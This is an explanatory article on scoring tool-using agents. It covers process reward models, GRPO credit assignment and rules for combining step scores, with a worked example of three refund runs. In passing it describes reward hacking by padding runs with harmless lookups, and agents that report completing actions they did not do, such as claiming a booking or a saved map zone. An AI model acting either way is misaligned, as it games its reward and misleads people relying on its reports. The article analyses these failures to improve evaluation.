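# Turning step-level judgments into trajectory-level preferences for tool-using agents

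## Agents, step judgments and preferences between trajectories

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that it can operate, such as a customer database, a payment system or a code interpreter. On each pass through a loop, the model writes some reasoning and then a tool call or a message. A program around the model carries out any tool call and adds the result to the model's context before the model writes again. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (Cheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program for simulated retail customer service. At every turn, the program treats the model's output as a reply to the customer, a tool call or a decision to stop, and it ends the run at a maximum number of turns. Mixing written reasoning with actions goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which added free text to the list of things an agent may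 do.

One pass through the loop is a step: the agent's reasoning, its tool call or message, and the result that comes back. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps from the task instruction to the agent's stop. In the notation of Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, a study of data-analysis agents, a trajectory of $T$ steps looks like this (numbering the steps from 1):

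$$\tau = (u,\; z_1, a_1, o_1,\; \ldots,\; z_T, a_T, o_T)$$

Here $u$ is the instruction, $z_t$ the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the resulting observation. The number of steps, $T$, can be large. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, puts agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites one software-engineering setup where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

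Two runs of the same agent on the same task rarely match, because the model samples its words from probabilities. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs on one task and 50% on another. This variation makes agents harder to measure, but it also makes trajectories worth comparing, since there would be nothing to choose between if every run were the same.

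### One refund, three trajectories

Suppose a shop has charged a customer twice for one order, and an agent must refund the duplicate charge. Three runs of the agent produce three trajectories. A judge, which could be a person or another language model, reads each step and gives it a step score between 0 and 1.

| Trajectory | What the agent does | Step scores | Refund issued? |
|---|---|---|---|
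| A | Reads the refund policy; looks up the wrong customer; searches again and finds the right account; issues the refund; tells the customer | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Yes |
| B | Asks the customer to restate the problem; reads the refund policy; hands the case to a human colleague, unfinished | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | No |
| C | Makes nine harmless lookups (order history, delivery status, address and so on); stops without a refund | 0.85 nine times, then 0.3 | No |

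The numbers are illustrative. The meaning of a score of 0.85 depends on the judge, but for now it is enough to know that higher is better.

Only A completes the task, and the shop can find this out without reading the steps. Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For a refund task much like this one, Anthropic sketches a check that the ticket's status is "resolved" and the refund's is "processed". The sketch also includes graders that check whether the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, sent a confirmation and finished within ten turns.

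An outcome reward is a score for the final result alone. In the simplest version,

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final state contains the correct refund} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so A earns 1 while B and C earn 0.

### What a verdict on a trajectory is good for

Best-of-N is the easiest way to use verdicts because it requires no training. It means sampling N trajectories for a task and keeping the one with the highest score. The result depends heavily on the scorer, and with a bad one, more samples can lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues tried several judges on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. With a 72-billion-parameter judge built for mathematics, going from 8 candidates to 16 lowered accuracy from 31.33% to 29.11%. With their own 4-billion-parameter judge, which can run code to check a step, the same change raised accuracy from 39.77% to 40.89%. Sampling is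 also riskier when agents move money. Three live runs of the refund task could issue three refunds, so the candidates have to run in a simulated copy of the system or stop before the payment.

A verdict can also produce training data in the form of a preference pair, which consists of two trajectories for the same task with one marked better, such as A over B. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the agent's model on such pairs to make the better trajectory more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model. Pairs can also train judges. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a project on software-engineering agents, used preferences between trajectories to train a judge that scores finished runs against a rubric. A pair records that A was better than B, but not how much better it was or which of A's five steps made it better.

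Reinforcement learning, the third use, needs a little more vocabulary. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives probabilities to possible next actions:

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything in the trajectory before the action and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. Training lets the policy act, scores the results and shifts $\theta$ so that higher-scoring behavior becomes likelier. The return of an action is the reward credited to it from that step onward, ordinarily the sum $r_t + \ldots + r_T$. When the only reward arrives at the end, every action in the trajectory has the same return.

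A return means little without something to compare it with. A refund that succeeds 99 times in 100 whatever the agent does is no credit to any action. The advantage supplies the comparison:

$$A(h_t, a_t) = Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$$

$Q$ is the expected return after taking this action, and $V$ is the expected return from the same point before the policy has picked an action. Training makes the action more likely if $Q - V$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

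Estimating $V$ used to require a second network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ trajectories for one task and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

With the three refund runs as the group, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation 0.47, so A gets an advantage of about +1.41, and B and C get about −0.71 each. Standard GRPO then assigns each trajectory's advantage to every token the model wrote in it, so A's wrong lookup gets +1.41, the same as the refund.

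*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for tasks whose results hardly vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. By the formula, a lone success among 64 gets an advantage of about 7.9, while a success on a question that half the group solved gets 1. Whether this is a flaw is debatable, since a rare success on a hard task may be what the model should learn from.

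*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO a common foundation for training agents, and companies use it for production models. In *Salesforce Koa*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained an enterprise model with a GRPO variant. In the simulated dialogues, a judge reads the whole transcript and marks each of the customer's sub-questions as resolved or not. The reward is the share resolved, except that it drops to zero if the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row. This exception adds a judgment about particular steps to a reward that otherwise depends only on results. The trained model passed 87% of tasks on a customer-service and sales benchmark, against 79% for the model it started from.

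### Why anyone scores the steps

Outcome rewards take little compute and measure what the customer wants, but they carry very little information per trajectory. If all the runs in a group fail, every reward is 0, no run differs from the average, and GRPO learns nothing from any of them. Chen and colleagues throw such groups away and sample again, which is sensible but takes a lot of compute when each run lasts dozens of turns. An outcome reward also can't rank B against C, whereas a judge of the process can. *SWE-TRACE* uses its rubric to tell failed runs apart by criteria such as which one got closer to the faulty code.

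This problem gets worse as runs get longer. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 causes a run to fail, and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of tool-using agents, likewise describes sparse outcome rewards as often insufficient for long runs.

Process supervision gives feedback on every step of a trajectory, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the whole. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats preferences between whole trajectories as an extension of outcome supervision, because the learner gets no feedback on individual steps. A model that scores each step is called a process reward model, or PRM. The idea developed in mathematics, where a "step" is a line of working and few or no tools are used.

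Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. They trained one model on final answers and another on full human-written solutions. The models had nearly the same rate of wrong answers, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their working differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's and 11.4% of the other's, though the raters disagreed enough that the size of this gap is uncertain. In one solution, the model correctly doubled a daily count of face masks to get the total for two days, but gave as its reason that "there are 2 days in a day".

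The best system in that study cut such errors to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work, even though its reward model was trained only on whether final answers were correct. The reward model's step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues rightly warned against expecting this in other domains. In arithmetic, wrong steps usually lead to a wrong answer, so the answer is a fair guide to whether the steps were right. But an agent that skips the identity check and refunds whoever asks will often still leave the database in the right state, so checking only the final state would miss the error.

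A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made PRMs popular. The team had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems, and used the resulting PRM only for best-of-N, not to train the solver. The PRM's picks were correct on 78.2% of the test problems, and it beat both an outcome-trained reward model and a majority vote at every N, by a margin that widened as N grew. Since the two reward models had learned from different data, the team repeated the comparison at small scale on identical data, with a large PRM replacing the human labelers. Step supervision won again at every dataset size. The team attributed this to credit assignment, since a step label marks where a solution went wrong, whereas a reward model trained on outcomes has to infer it. They left open whether the advantage would hold outside mathematics.

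There is at least one reason to doubt that it carries over unchanged. Both teams built their labels around the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues supervised nothing after it, and Uesato and colleagues marked every later step incorrect. That is reasonable for a proof, but agents often recover from mistakes, and sometimes have to make a few to learn what the environment contains. Under Uesato and colleagues' convention, if the wrong lookup counts as a major mistake, all of A's later steps are marked incorrect too, including the refund. Qiu and colleagues found that existing PRMs similarly often gave very low scores to recoverable errors in runs that eventually reached the right answer.

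### From steps to a verdict, and back

Even a good judge of steps leaves two problems. To compare solutions at all, Lightman and colleagues needed one number for each, and they multiplied the step scores together, calling this "an important but straightforward detail". For agents it is not so straightforward. The function that turns a trajectory's step scores into one trajectory score is an aggregation rule:

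$$S(\tau) = f(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_T)$$

The rule $f$ might take the minimum, product, mean, sum or last score, or it might be a learned aggregation, with weights or a form fitted to data on whole trajectories. The refund runs are hard for such rules to rank because A, the only success, contains the worst of all eighteen steps, while C fails despite nine high scores in a row. Once a policy trains on $S$, a badly chosen $f$ not only misranks some runs but also encourages reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better at the intended task. For example, if harmless lookups score 0.85 each and the rule adds up the scores, a policy can learn to make many lookups.

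The opposite problem is getting from a verdict on the whole trajectory back to its steps, which is necessary because training changes the probabilities of single actions. Deciding how much each action contributed to the trajectory's result is called credit assignment. GRPO gives every action in a trajectory the same credit, even in the multi-turn version in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), which weights trajectories by their number of turns when it computes the average. Finer methods exist, but the task is hard. Even when the verdict correctly puts A first, they have to reward step 3, where the agent found the right account, without also rewarding step 2, where it opened the wrong one.

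## What a step score measures

In the refund example, the judge gave A's wrong lookup a score of 0.2. That could be the probability that the lookup was correct, the probability that the customer still gets the refund, or a rating on a scale of good conduct. A rule that combines one of these quantities sensibly can give meaningless results for another. The scores below illustrate four readings for trajectory A, assuming the agent starts with a 0.70 chance of success.

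| Step of A | Probability that the step is correct | Value: chance of success after the step | Progress: change in value | Rubric mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the refund policy | 0.97 | 0.72 | +0.02 | 1 |
| Looks up the wrong customer | 0.10 | 0.65 | −0.07 | 0.5 |
| Finds the right account | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.20 | 1 |
| Issues the refund | 0.95 | 0.99 | +0.14 | 1 |
| Tells the customer | 0.98 | 1.00 | +0.01 | 1 |

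The wrong lookup is almost certainly a mistake, but it costs little because the agent can search again.

### The probability that a step is correct

This meaning of a step score comes from earlier work on PRMs in mathematics. A language model can replace the human labelers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team had a 72-billion-parameter model check every step of 860,000 solutions.

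Let $c_t$ be the probability that step $t$ is correct, given that all the steps before it were. The chain rule of probability then settles the aggregation:

$$P(\text{all } T \text{ steps correct}) = c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_T$$

The product for A is about 0.09. The arithmetic is correct, but the result doesn't measure what the shop wanted to know. A almost certainly contains a mistake, but it also issued the refund.

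Multiplying is exact only if each score is conditional on the earlier steps. If a judge scores every step in isolation, with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, the chance that they are all correct could lie anywhere in a range:

$$1 - \sum_{t}(1 - p_t) \;\le\; P(\text{all correct}) \;\le\; \min_t p_t$$

A negative lower limit counts as zero. Three steps at 0.9 each give a range from 0.7 to 0.9, and their product is 0.73. The minimum is therefore the most optimistic estimate consistent with the scores, and it is exact when the mistakes always occur together.

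### The probability of success from here

Because human labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, derived step labels from final answers. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, they cut a solution off after the step, had a language model write N endings, and counted how many reached the correct answer. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random continuations (rollouts). It measures value, the chance of eventual success from that point.

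Suppose that 6 of 8 endings are right. The soft label is the share of successes, and the hard label is 1 if any ending succeeded:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = 1$$

Eight rollouts give only a coarse estimate. The standard error of that 0.75 is about 0.15, so a neighboring step with 5 successes may be just as good. The hard label is even coarser, since one success in eight would also have produced a 1. With $N$ rollouts, a step with true value $v$ gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1-(1-v)^N$. For a poor step, from which one rollout in ten succeeds, that probability is 57% with 8 rollouts and 81% with 16.

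More rollouts therefore make hard labels more lenient. Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts but became less accurate with more, while soft labels moved closer to the human labels. They still trained on hard labels because it was simpler, and the resulting judges performed about as well as judges trained on soft labels.

*SCAN* (2025), which proposes a way to clean up Monte Carlo labels, identifies the amount of computation they require as a key challenge, along with noise. A shortcut is available in mathematics. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, uses binary search to find only the first wrong step, testing the middle of the solution and then the middle of the half that contains the error. Six or seven tests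 can then cover 64 steps. But the search assumes that a solution stays wrong after the first error. In trajectory A, the value falls and then recovers, so a test at step 3 would suggest that nothing had gone wrong before it.

Zhang and colleagues found that judges trained on Monte Carlo labels, which measure value, did worse at finding errors than judges trained on correctness labels. They tested the judges on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The average scores (F1, explained below) were 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels, 46.5 with labels from the 72-billion-parameter model, and 56.5 with human labels, although the human set was less than a third as large. The Monte Carlo and model labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, so the gap between those two scores comes from the labeling. Monte Carlo labels can misjudge a step because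 a model can reach a right answer after a wrong step, or make a mistake later after a right one. When the team kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo and model labels put the error in the same place, about 40% of the data, the judge did about as well as the one trained on all the model's labels.

The order reversed on best-of-8 selection, with averages of 65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%, and none of the three beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. So the study is good evidence that value labels make poor correctness labels, but much weaker evidence that they measure value badly, and value is often what one wants to know for an agent.

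*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) defines an agent's step score this way, as the expected return after an action. (The method is called AgentPRM, a name that a second 2025 paper, discussed below, uses for something different.) Choudhury runs the agent many times from the beginning instead of restarting it in the middle of a task, groups the trajectories that share the same history and next action, and uses each group's average return as the label. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, three rounds of training with a judge trained on these labels raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. The method depends on histories that repeat exactly. This happens in a game with short commands, but rarely in customer service, where people word their complaints differently. Most groups there would contain a single trajectory, and the label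 would be that trajectory's outcome.

Value also depends on which agent is acting, because a stronger agent can succeed from a worse position. A judge trained on one policy's runs becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In one of Choudhury's runs, with a judge trained on 10,000 trajectories, the success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% while the judge's scores kept rising. Choudhury's remedies are to retrain the judge in each round and to keep the new policy close to the old one.

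In theory, the last value is enough to score a trajectory. It is the probability of success given everything that has happened, so exact earlier values add no information. Multiplying the values counts the same future repeatedly, so an agent with a steady 0.9 chance of success over ten steps would get a product of 0.35. The minimum is no better, since for A it is 0.65, the value when the agent had the wrong account open. Yet Wang and colleagues took the minimum of scores trained on value labels, and Zhang and colleagues took the product, both following earlier work on correctness. This probably does less damage in mathematics, where a solution seldom recovers from a mistake. Real judges are also noisy, so earlier scores may help to average out their errors, but only measured comparisons of the rules can settle whether they do.

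### The change in that probability

A high value can reflect a good action or just a good position that the agent inherited. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore want a judge to capture progress as well, meaning the difference that a step makes. Writing $v_t$ for the value after step $t$ and $v_0$ for the value at the start, progress is $v_t - v_{t-1}$, which can be negative. Added up over a trajectory, everything in the middle cancels:

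$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_t - v_{t-1}) = v_T - v_0$$

For A, the sum is 1.00 − 0.70 = 0.30. Runs of the same task start from the same $v_0$, so total progress ranks them as the last value does. A lookup that leaves the value unchanged adds zero, so padding a run with such lookups doesn't raise its total. Taking the mean would divide the total by $T$, which favors shorter successes and longer failures.

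Subtracting one Monte Carlo estimate from another is a poor way to measure progress because the estimates are noisy. With 8 rollouts at each step and values near 0.75, the difference has a standard error of about 0.2, and most of A's steps change the value by less than that. Xi and colleagues instead use temporal-difference learning, which trains a predictor partly on its own predictions for later steps. They run the agent to the end 16 times per task. In each run, the last step's label is the actual outcome. Each earlier step's label blends the outcome with the judge's current scores for that step and the ones after it, so the labels improve as the judge does. They train the judge to match both the value label and the change in value from the step before. Training without the change target made the judge's selections worse.

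Monte Carlo labels needed 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on a simulated web shop and 2.8 times as many in a grid-world game. The judges trained on them were also slightly worse at picking the best of 64 runs, scoring 72.0 against 74.0 in the shop and 93.1 against 94.4 in the game. But these Monte Carlo labels were hard labels, the lenient kind, from 16 rollouts, and soft labels might have narrowed the gap.

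### Fit to a rubric

A rubric is a written set of criteria with marks attached, which a person or a model applies to label each step. DataPRM, Qiu and colleagues' judge for data-analysis agents, uses three marks: 1 for a sound step that advances the solution, 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct, and 0 for a mistake that leads to a dead end. To make the labels, one model did a first pass and explained the errors. Human experts then checked the explanations for the main types of error, and a second model used those cases as examples when assigning the final marks. In 100 spot checks, the second model agreed with the humans 86% of the time. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a judge for agents that operate a computer through its screen, sorts each step into one of nine classes, each with a score that people chose.

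There is no single correct way to aggregate such marks, because the distances between them are a convention. Qiu and colleagues' rubric gives correctable errors 0.5. Under it, a run that earns 1 and 0 has the same mean as a run that earns 0.5 and 0.5. If correctable errors earned 0.6 instead, the second run would have the higher mean, and at 0.4 it would have the lower one, for the same steps. Ranking runs by their minimum or last score gives the same result under any renumbering that keeps the marks in order, but that alone is a weak reason to use either. A step rubric doesn't specify how many clumsy steps are as bad as one serious mistake, which is a judgment about whole trajectories.

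Rubrics also tend to mix the other meanings of a step score. In DataPRM's rubric, a step must be correct and make progress to score 1. The choice between 0.5 and 0 depends on whether the agent can still recover, which is a matter of value.

### Why tool use differs from mathematics

Many tool calls can't be judged right or wrong as soon as they are made, the way a line of algebra can. In one of Qiu and colleagues' cases, an agent opened an unfamiliar data file, guessed that it had a column named "dataset", and got an error message. The guess was wrong, but it was also part of finding out what the file contained. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there.

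Mistakes are often reversible too. An agent that clicks the wrong link can press the back button, which takes one extra step. That click gets the same correctness score as a fatal error, but its value score barely changes.

Then there are failures that aren't the agent's fault. Suppose that a payment service times out after a perfectly good refund call. In the notation of the previous section, the progress of the step splits into two parts:

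$$v_t - v_{t-1} = \underbrace{Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)}_{\text{the agent's choice}} + \underbrace{V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{luck of the result}}$$

The first part is the advantage, the only part the agent deserves credit or blame for. Xi and colleagues assume that the same action always produces the same result, which makes the second part zero. That assumption suits their simulators, but Choudhury describes agents' environments as unpredictable, which seems closer to the truth for live services. There, measuring progress after the result comes back would count a timeout against the agent. Qiu and colleagues filtered timeouts and broken files out of their training data, which avoids mislabeling them but also gives the judge few examples to learn from.

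Monte Carlo labels work worst when actions have lasting effects, such as making a payment. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that each continuation may change the environment, which makes the estimates noisy and resource-intensive. They also found that 95% of failed trajectories were still unrecoverable after backtracking one step, and 76% after backtracking four. They conclude that a judge should score a tool call before the agent makes it.

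The agent's own preference is a poor substitute for such a score. At 49% of the decision points that they examined, the tool that the model ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative. So Li and colleagues train their judge on pairs of possible next calls, with labels from three sources:

- In logs of past runs, the label is the share of runs that succeeded after each tool in a similar context.
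- A simulator assigns success probabilities to tools, and to moves between tools, based on how often they occur in the logs. It multiplies them along a path.
- A language model imagines how the task would continue after each call and judges whether it would succeed.

None of this involves a live system, which is its appeal. But only the logs record what happened after a call, and they cover only the calls that agents made.

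### How accurate step judges are

*ToolPRMBench* tests judges on 984 decisions, each with a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Some wrong actions come from replaying a known good trajectory and letting a model choose differently at one point. Others come from complete failed runs, which a language model reviewed afterward to find the first mistake and propose a correction. Three models voted on the pairs, and human judgments agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample of 100.

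Guessing would score 50%. The 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 74.4% and 75.1%, while four PRMs built for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained for tool use scored highest, at 78.6%, but its training data included examples from two of the benchmark's four parts, and it scored below both GPT-5 and Claude on the other two.

On one part, a set of function-calling tasks, GPT-5 and Claude scored below 50%, even though both had helped check the labels. In one task, the user wants some files copied, but the obvious copy command is wrong because the tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. Judges that scored below 50% often made best-of-8 results worse than no selection.

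Data analysis also has silent errors, in which code runs without an error message but produces the wrong result. In one of Qiu and colleagues' cases, an agent reported drawing a 5.5 km risk zone on a map but saved the image without the zone. An existing PRM marked the step correct. DataPRM can run code to check such claims. When picking from 16 candidates on DABStep, a version of DataPRM that only reasoned in text reached 38.89%, compared with 38.00% for a majority vote. Letting it run code raised this to 39.77%, and adding the three-mark rubric raised it to 40.89%. These gains are small, and the checking uses about three times as many tokens as GenPRM, a text-only judge.

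CUAStepBench, by Wan and colleagues, is the most detailed test of single steps, with 278 tasks in 177 applications. People labeled each of the 5,634 steps as correct or incorrect and also judged each trajectory as a whole. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are real errors) with recall (the share of real errors that get flagged).

| Judge | F1 on trajectories | F1 on wrong steps |
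|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge with two large models | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| SeekJudge with its own 9-billion-parameter model | 74.2 | 38.0 |
| CUAJudge, an earlier judge, with GPT-5-mini | 68.5 | 37.9 |
| Human expert, judging without the labels | 82.2 | not measured |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because only about 500 of the steps are errors, and F1 tends to be lower when the target is rare. Flagging every step would score about 16, while approving every trajectory would score about 69, since the human expert's figures imply that roughly half the runs succeeded. Relative to these baselines, the trajectory score of 68.5 looks like the weaker result. The benchmark is also deliberately hard, because the team kept the cases that SeekJudge was unsure about.

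Even so, the best step judge in the table missed 57% of the errors, and about half of the steps it flagged were correct. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged around 4% of the correct steps. The average trajectory has about 20 steps. If false alarms were independent, an aggregation rule that rejects a trajectory for a single flagged step would reject nearly 60% of flawless trajectories of that length.

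Finding the one step that caused a failure is harder still. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines this decisive step as the earliest one that introduces the error responsible for the failure. Judges tend to pick a step that comes too late. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent's attempts to recover in the following steps also went wrong. Those attempts can look worse than the click. If the values were exact, progress would point to step 12, because the chance of success drops there. The values themselves would stay low for the rest of the run, so they would not single out any step.

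SOAP computes an error score for each step from a language model's internal activations, rather than prompting a model for a judgment. It then propagates these scores from later steps back to the earlier steps they draw on, which it infers from the model's attention patterns. On failed runs from the Who&When benchmark, GPT-4o, given the whole record at once, identified the decisive step in 14.8% of the automatically generated runs and 6.9% of the hand-crafted ones. SOAP, using a 9-billion-parameter model, reached 47.6% and 34.5%, so it was still wrong more often than right on both sets.

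## Minimum, product, mean, sum and last score compared

The table applies six fixed rules to the three refund runs. The last column gives the run that best-of-N would keep.

| Rule | Formula | A: refund issued | B: handed over unfinished | C: padded, no refund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | B |
| Product | $\prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ | 0.131 | 0.216 | 0.069 | B |
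| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.795 | C |
| Sum | $\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t$ | 3.8 | 1.8 | 7.95 | C |
| Last score | $s_T$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 | A |

Only the last score and the maximum choose the run that issued the refund, and both do so largely by chance. The last score works here because the final step of each run happens to reflect how the run ended. If the judge had given A's closing message 0.5 for a clumsy tone, the last score would have chosen B. The maximum would still have given A 0.9 if the agent had read the refund policy and then stopped without issuing the refund.

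The mean's mistake depends on how much padding C contains. With $n$ harmless lookups before the final step, C's mean is

$$0.85 - \frac{0.55}{n+1}$$

If C has four lookups instead of nine, its mean score is 0.74, and A correctly ranks first with a mean of 0.76. A fifth lookup puts C first by sum, and a sixth puts it first by mean as well. C leaves the customer without a refund in all of these cases.

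Suppose a run has 20 steps, all scored 0.95. The next table shows how two changes to this run affect its score under each rule.

| Rule | Original run | One middle step drops to 0.2 | Thirty more steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.36 | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 19.0 | 18.3 | 47.5 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

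Under the product, thirty extra good steps cost about as much as one serious mistake.

### Whether good steps can offset a bad one

The mean and the sum let enough good steps cancel out a bad one. Suppose an agent skips the identity check, which scores 0, and then takes 19 steps that each score 0.95. Its mean is 0.9025, slightly higher than that of a run in which all 20 steps score 0.90. The minimum and the product would both give the first run 0, because under these rules a single zero makes the whole score 0.

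If an agent has already made one mistake scored 0.2, five more like it leave the minimum unchanged, but each one lowers the product. The minimum is therefore the same for a run with one bad step as for a run in which every step is that bad.

Some compensation is desirable for agents, since A's wrong lookup did no harm once the agent found the right account. But the mean doesn't depend on whether a good step repaired the bad one. Reading the refund policy offsets the wrong lookup as much as finding the right account does. The last score allows the most compensation, because it ignores everything before the final step. This is reasonable if the score measures value, for the reason given in the previous section. If the score only measures whether the final message was correct, a polite summary of a refund to the wrong customer could get the top score.

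### Dependence on length

A product of fifty scores of 0.98 is 0.36. A five-step run scored 0.82 throughout gets 0.37, so the product prefers it to a run ten times as long with much better steps. The reason is easiest to see in logarithms:

$$\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log s_t$$

Each step that scores below 1 lowers the product. This is appropriate if the scores are true conditional probabilities, since an agent with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at every step has only a 36% chance of getting through fifty of them. But if the judge gives 0.98 to steps that are certainly fine because it rarely gives a 1, the product penalizes long runs even when they contain no mistakes.

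The sum has the opposite bias, because every step that scores above zero raises it. Its ranking also depends on where the scale's zero is set. Subtracting 0.85 from every step score changes no comparison between single steps, but the totals become −0.45 for A, −0.75 for B and −0.55 for C, so A ranks first. Any offset between 0.83 and 1 also puts A first, but finding that range required knowing which run succeeded, and another task would need a different range. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the ranking by mean.

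Taking the $T$-th root of the product gives the geometric mean, which removes the product's automatic penalty for length. It scores the refund runs at 0.67, 0.60 and 0.77 and so ranks the padded C first, because filler steps can raise the geometric mean just as they can raise the arithmetic mean.

The minimum also depends on a run's length, but less visibly. If a judge's scores for good steps are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the lowest score is 0.83 on average in a five-step run and 0.80 in a fifty-step run. This small difference matters less than the extra chances a longer run gives the judge to make a serious error.

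### Sensitivity to the judge's errors

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags at least one step of a faultless run is

$$1 - 0.95^{T}$$

If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each good step, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a flawless run is 64% for 20 steps and 92% for 50. To keep this chance below 10% for a 50-step run, the judge could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of good steps. SeekJudge, the screen-operating judge discussed in the previous section, wrongly flagged around 4%.

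For best-of-N, rejecting a candidate outright matters less than ranking it correctly, since a false alarm does no harm if every other candidate has one too. Problems arise when candidates differ in length. A five-step run that gives up early has a 77% chance of avoiding false alarms, while a careful 50-step run has an 8% chance. The minimum may therefore rank runs that quit early higher, even when the judge doesn't score quitting higher on any single step.

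Real errors tend to cluster, which violates the formula's assumption of independence. *SCAN* compared Monte Carlo labels with human labels on 3,400 mathematics solutions. The Monte Carlo labels that placed an error too early came mostly from questions that the labeling model usually got wrong. A judge trained on such labels may therefore cluster its false alarms on hard tasks. Fewer faultless runs would then fail than the formula predicts, but those failures would be concentrated on the tasks where good runs are rarest.

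The mean is much less sensitive to a false alarm. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 on one step lowers it by 0.035 in a 20-step run and 0.014 in a 50-step run, but a real mistake of the same size has no larger effect. As runs get longer, the effect of one mistake shrinks in proportion to the length, but random variation in the mean shrinks only with the square root of the length. If step scores vary randomly by about 0.1, a five-step run's mean varies by about 0.045, and a real mistake lowers it by 0.14. At fifty steps both figures are about 0.014, so the mistake is hard to distinguish from noise. Averaging is safer when quality varies across the whole run, but it is poor at detecting one decisive error in a long run.

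The last score has a 5% false-alarm rate regardless of trajectory length. However, the trajectory's score then depends on a single judgment, with no other scores to correct it.

### Between the mean and the minimum

Two families of rules fill the gap between averaging and taking the worst step. A power mean raises the scores to a power $p$, averages them and then reverses the power:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

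Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary mean, and $M_p$ approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. As $p$ becomes more negative, low scores have more influence and $M_p$ approaches the minimum. For large positive $p$, it approaches the maximum.

A soft minimum does something similar with exponentials:

$$m_\beta = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\beta s_t}\right)$$

It is close to the mean when $\beta$ is near 0 and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ grows. For the refund runs it gives:

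| Run | Mean | $\beta = 5$ | $\beta = 10$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
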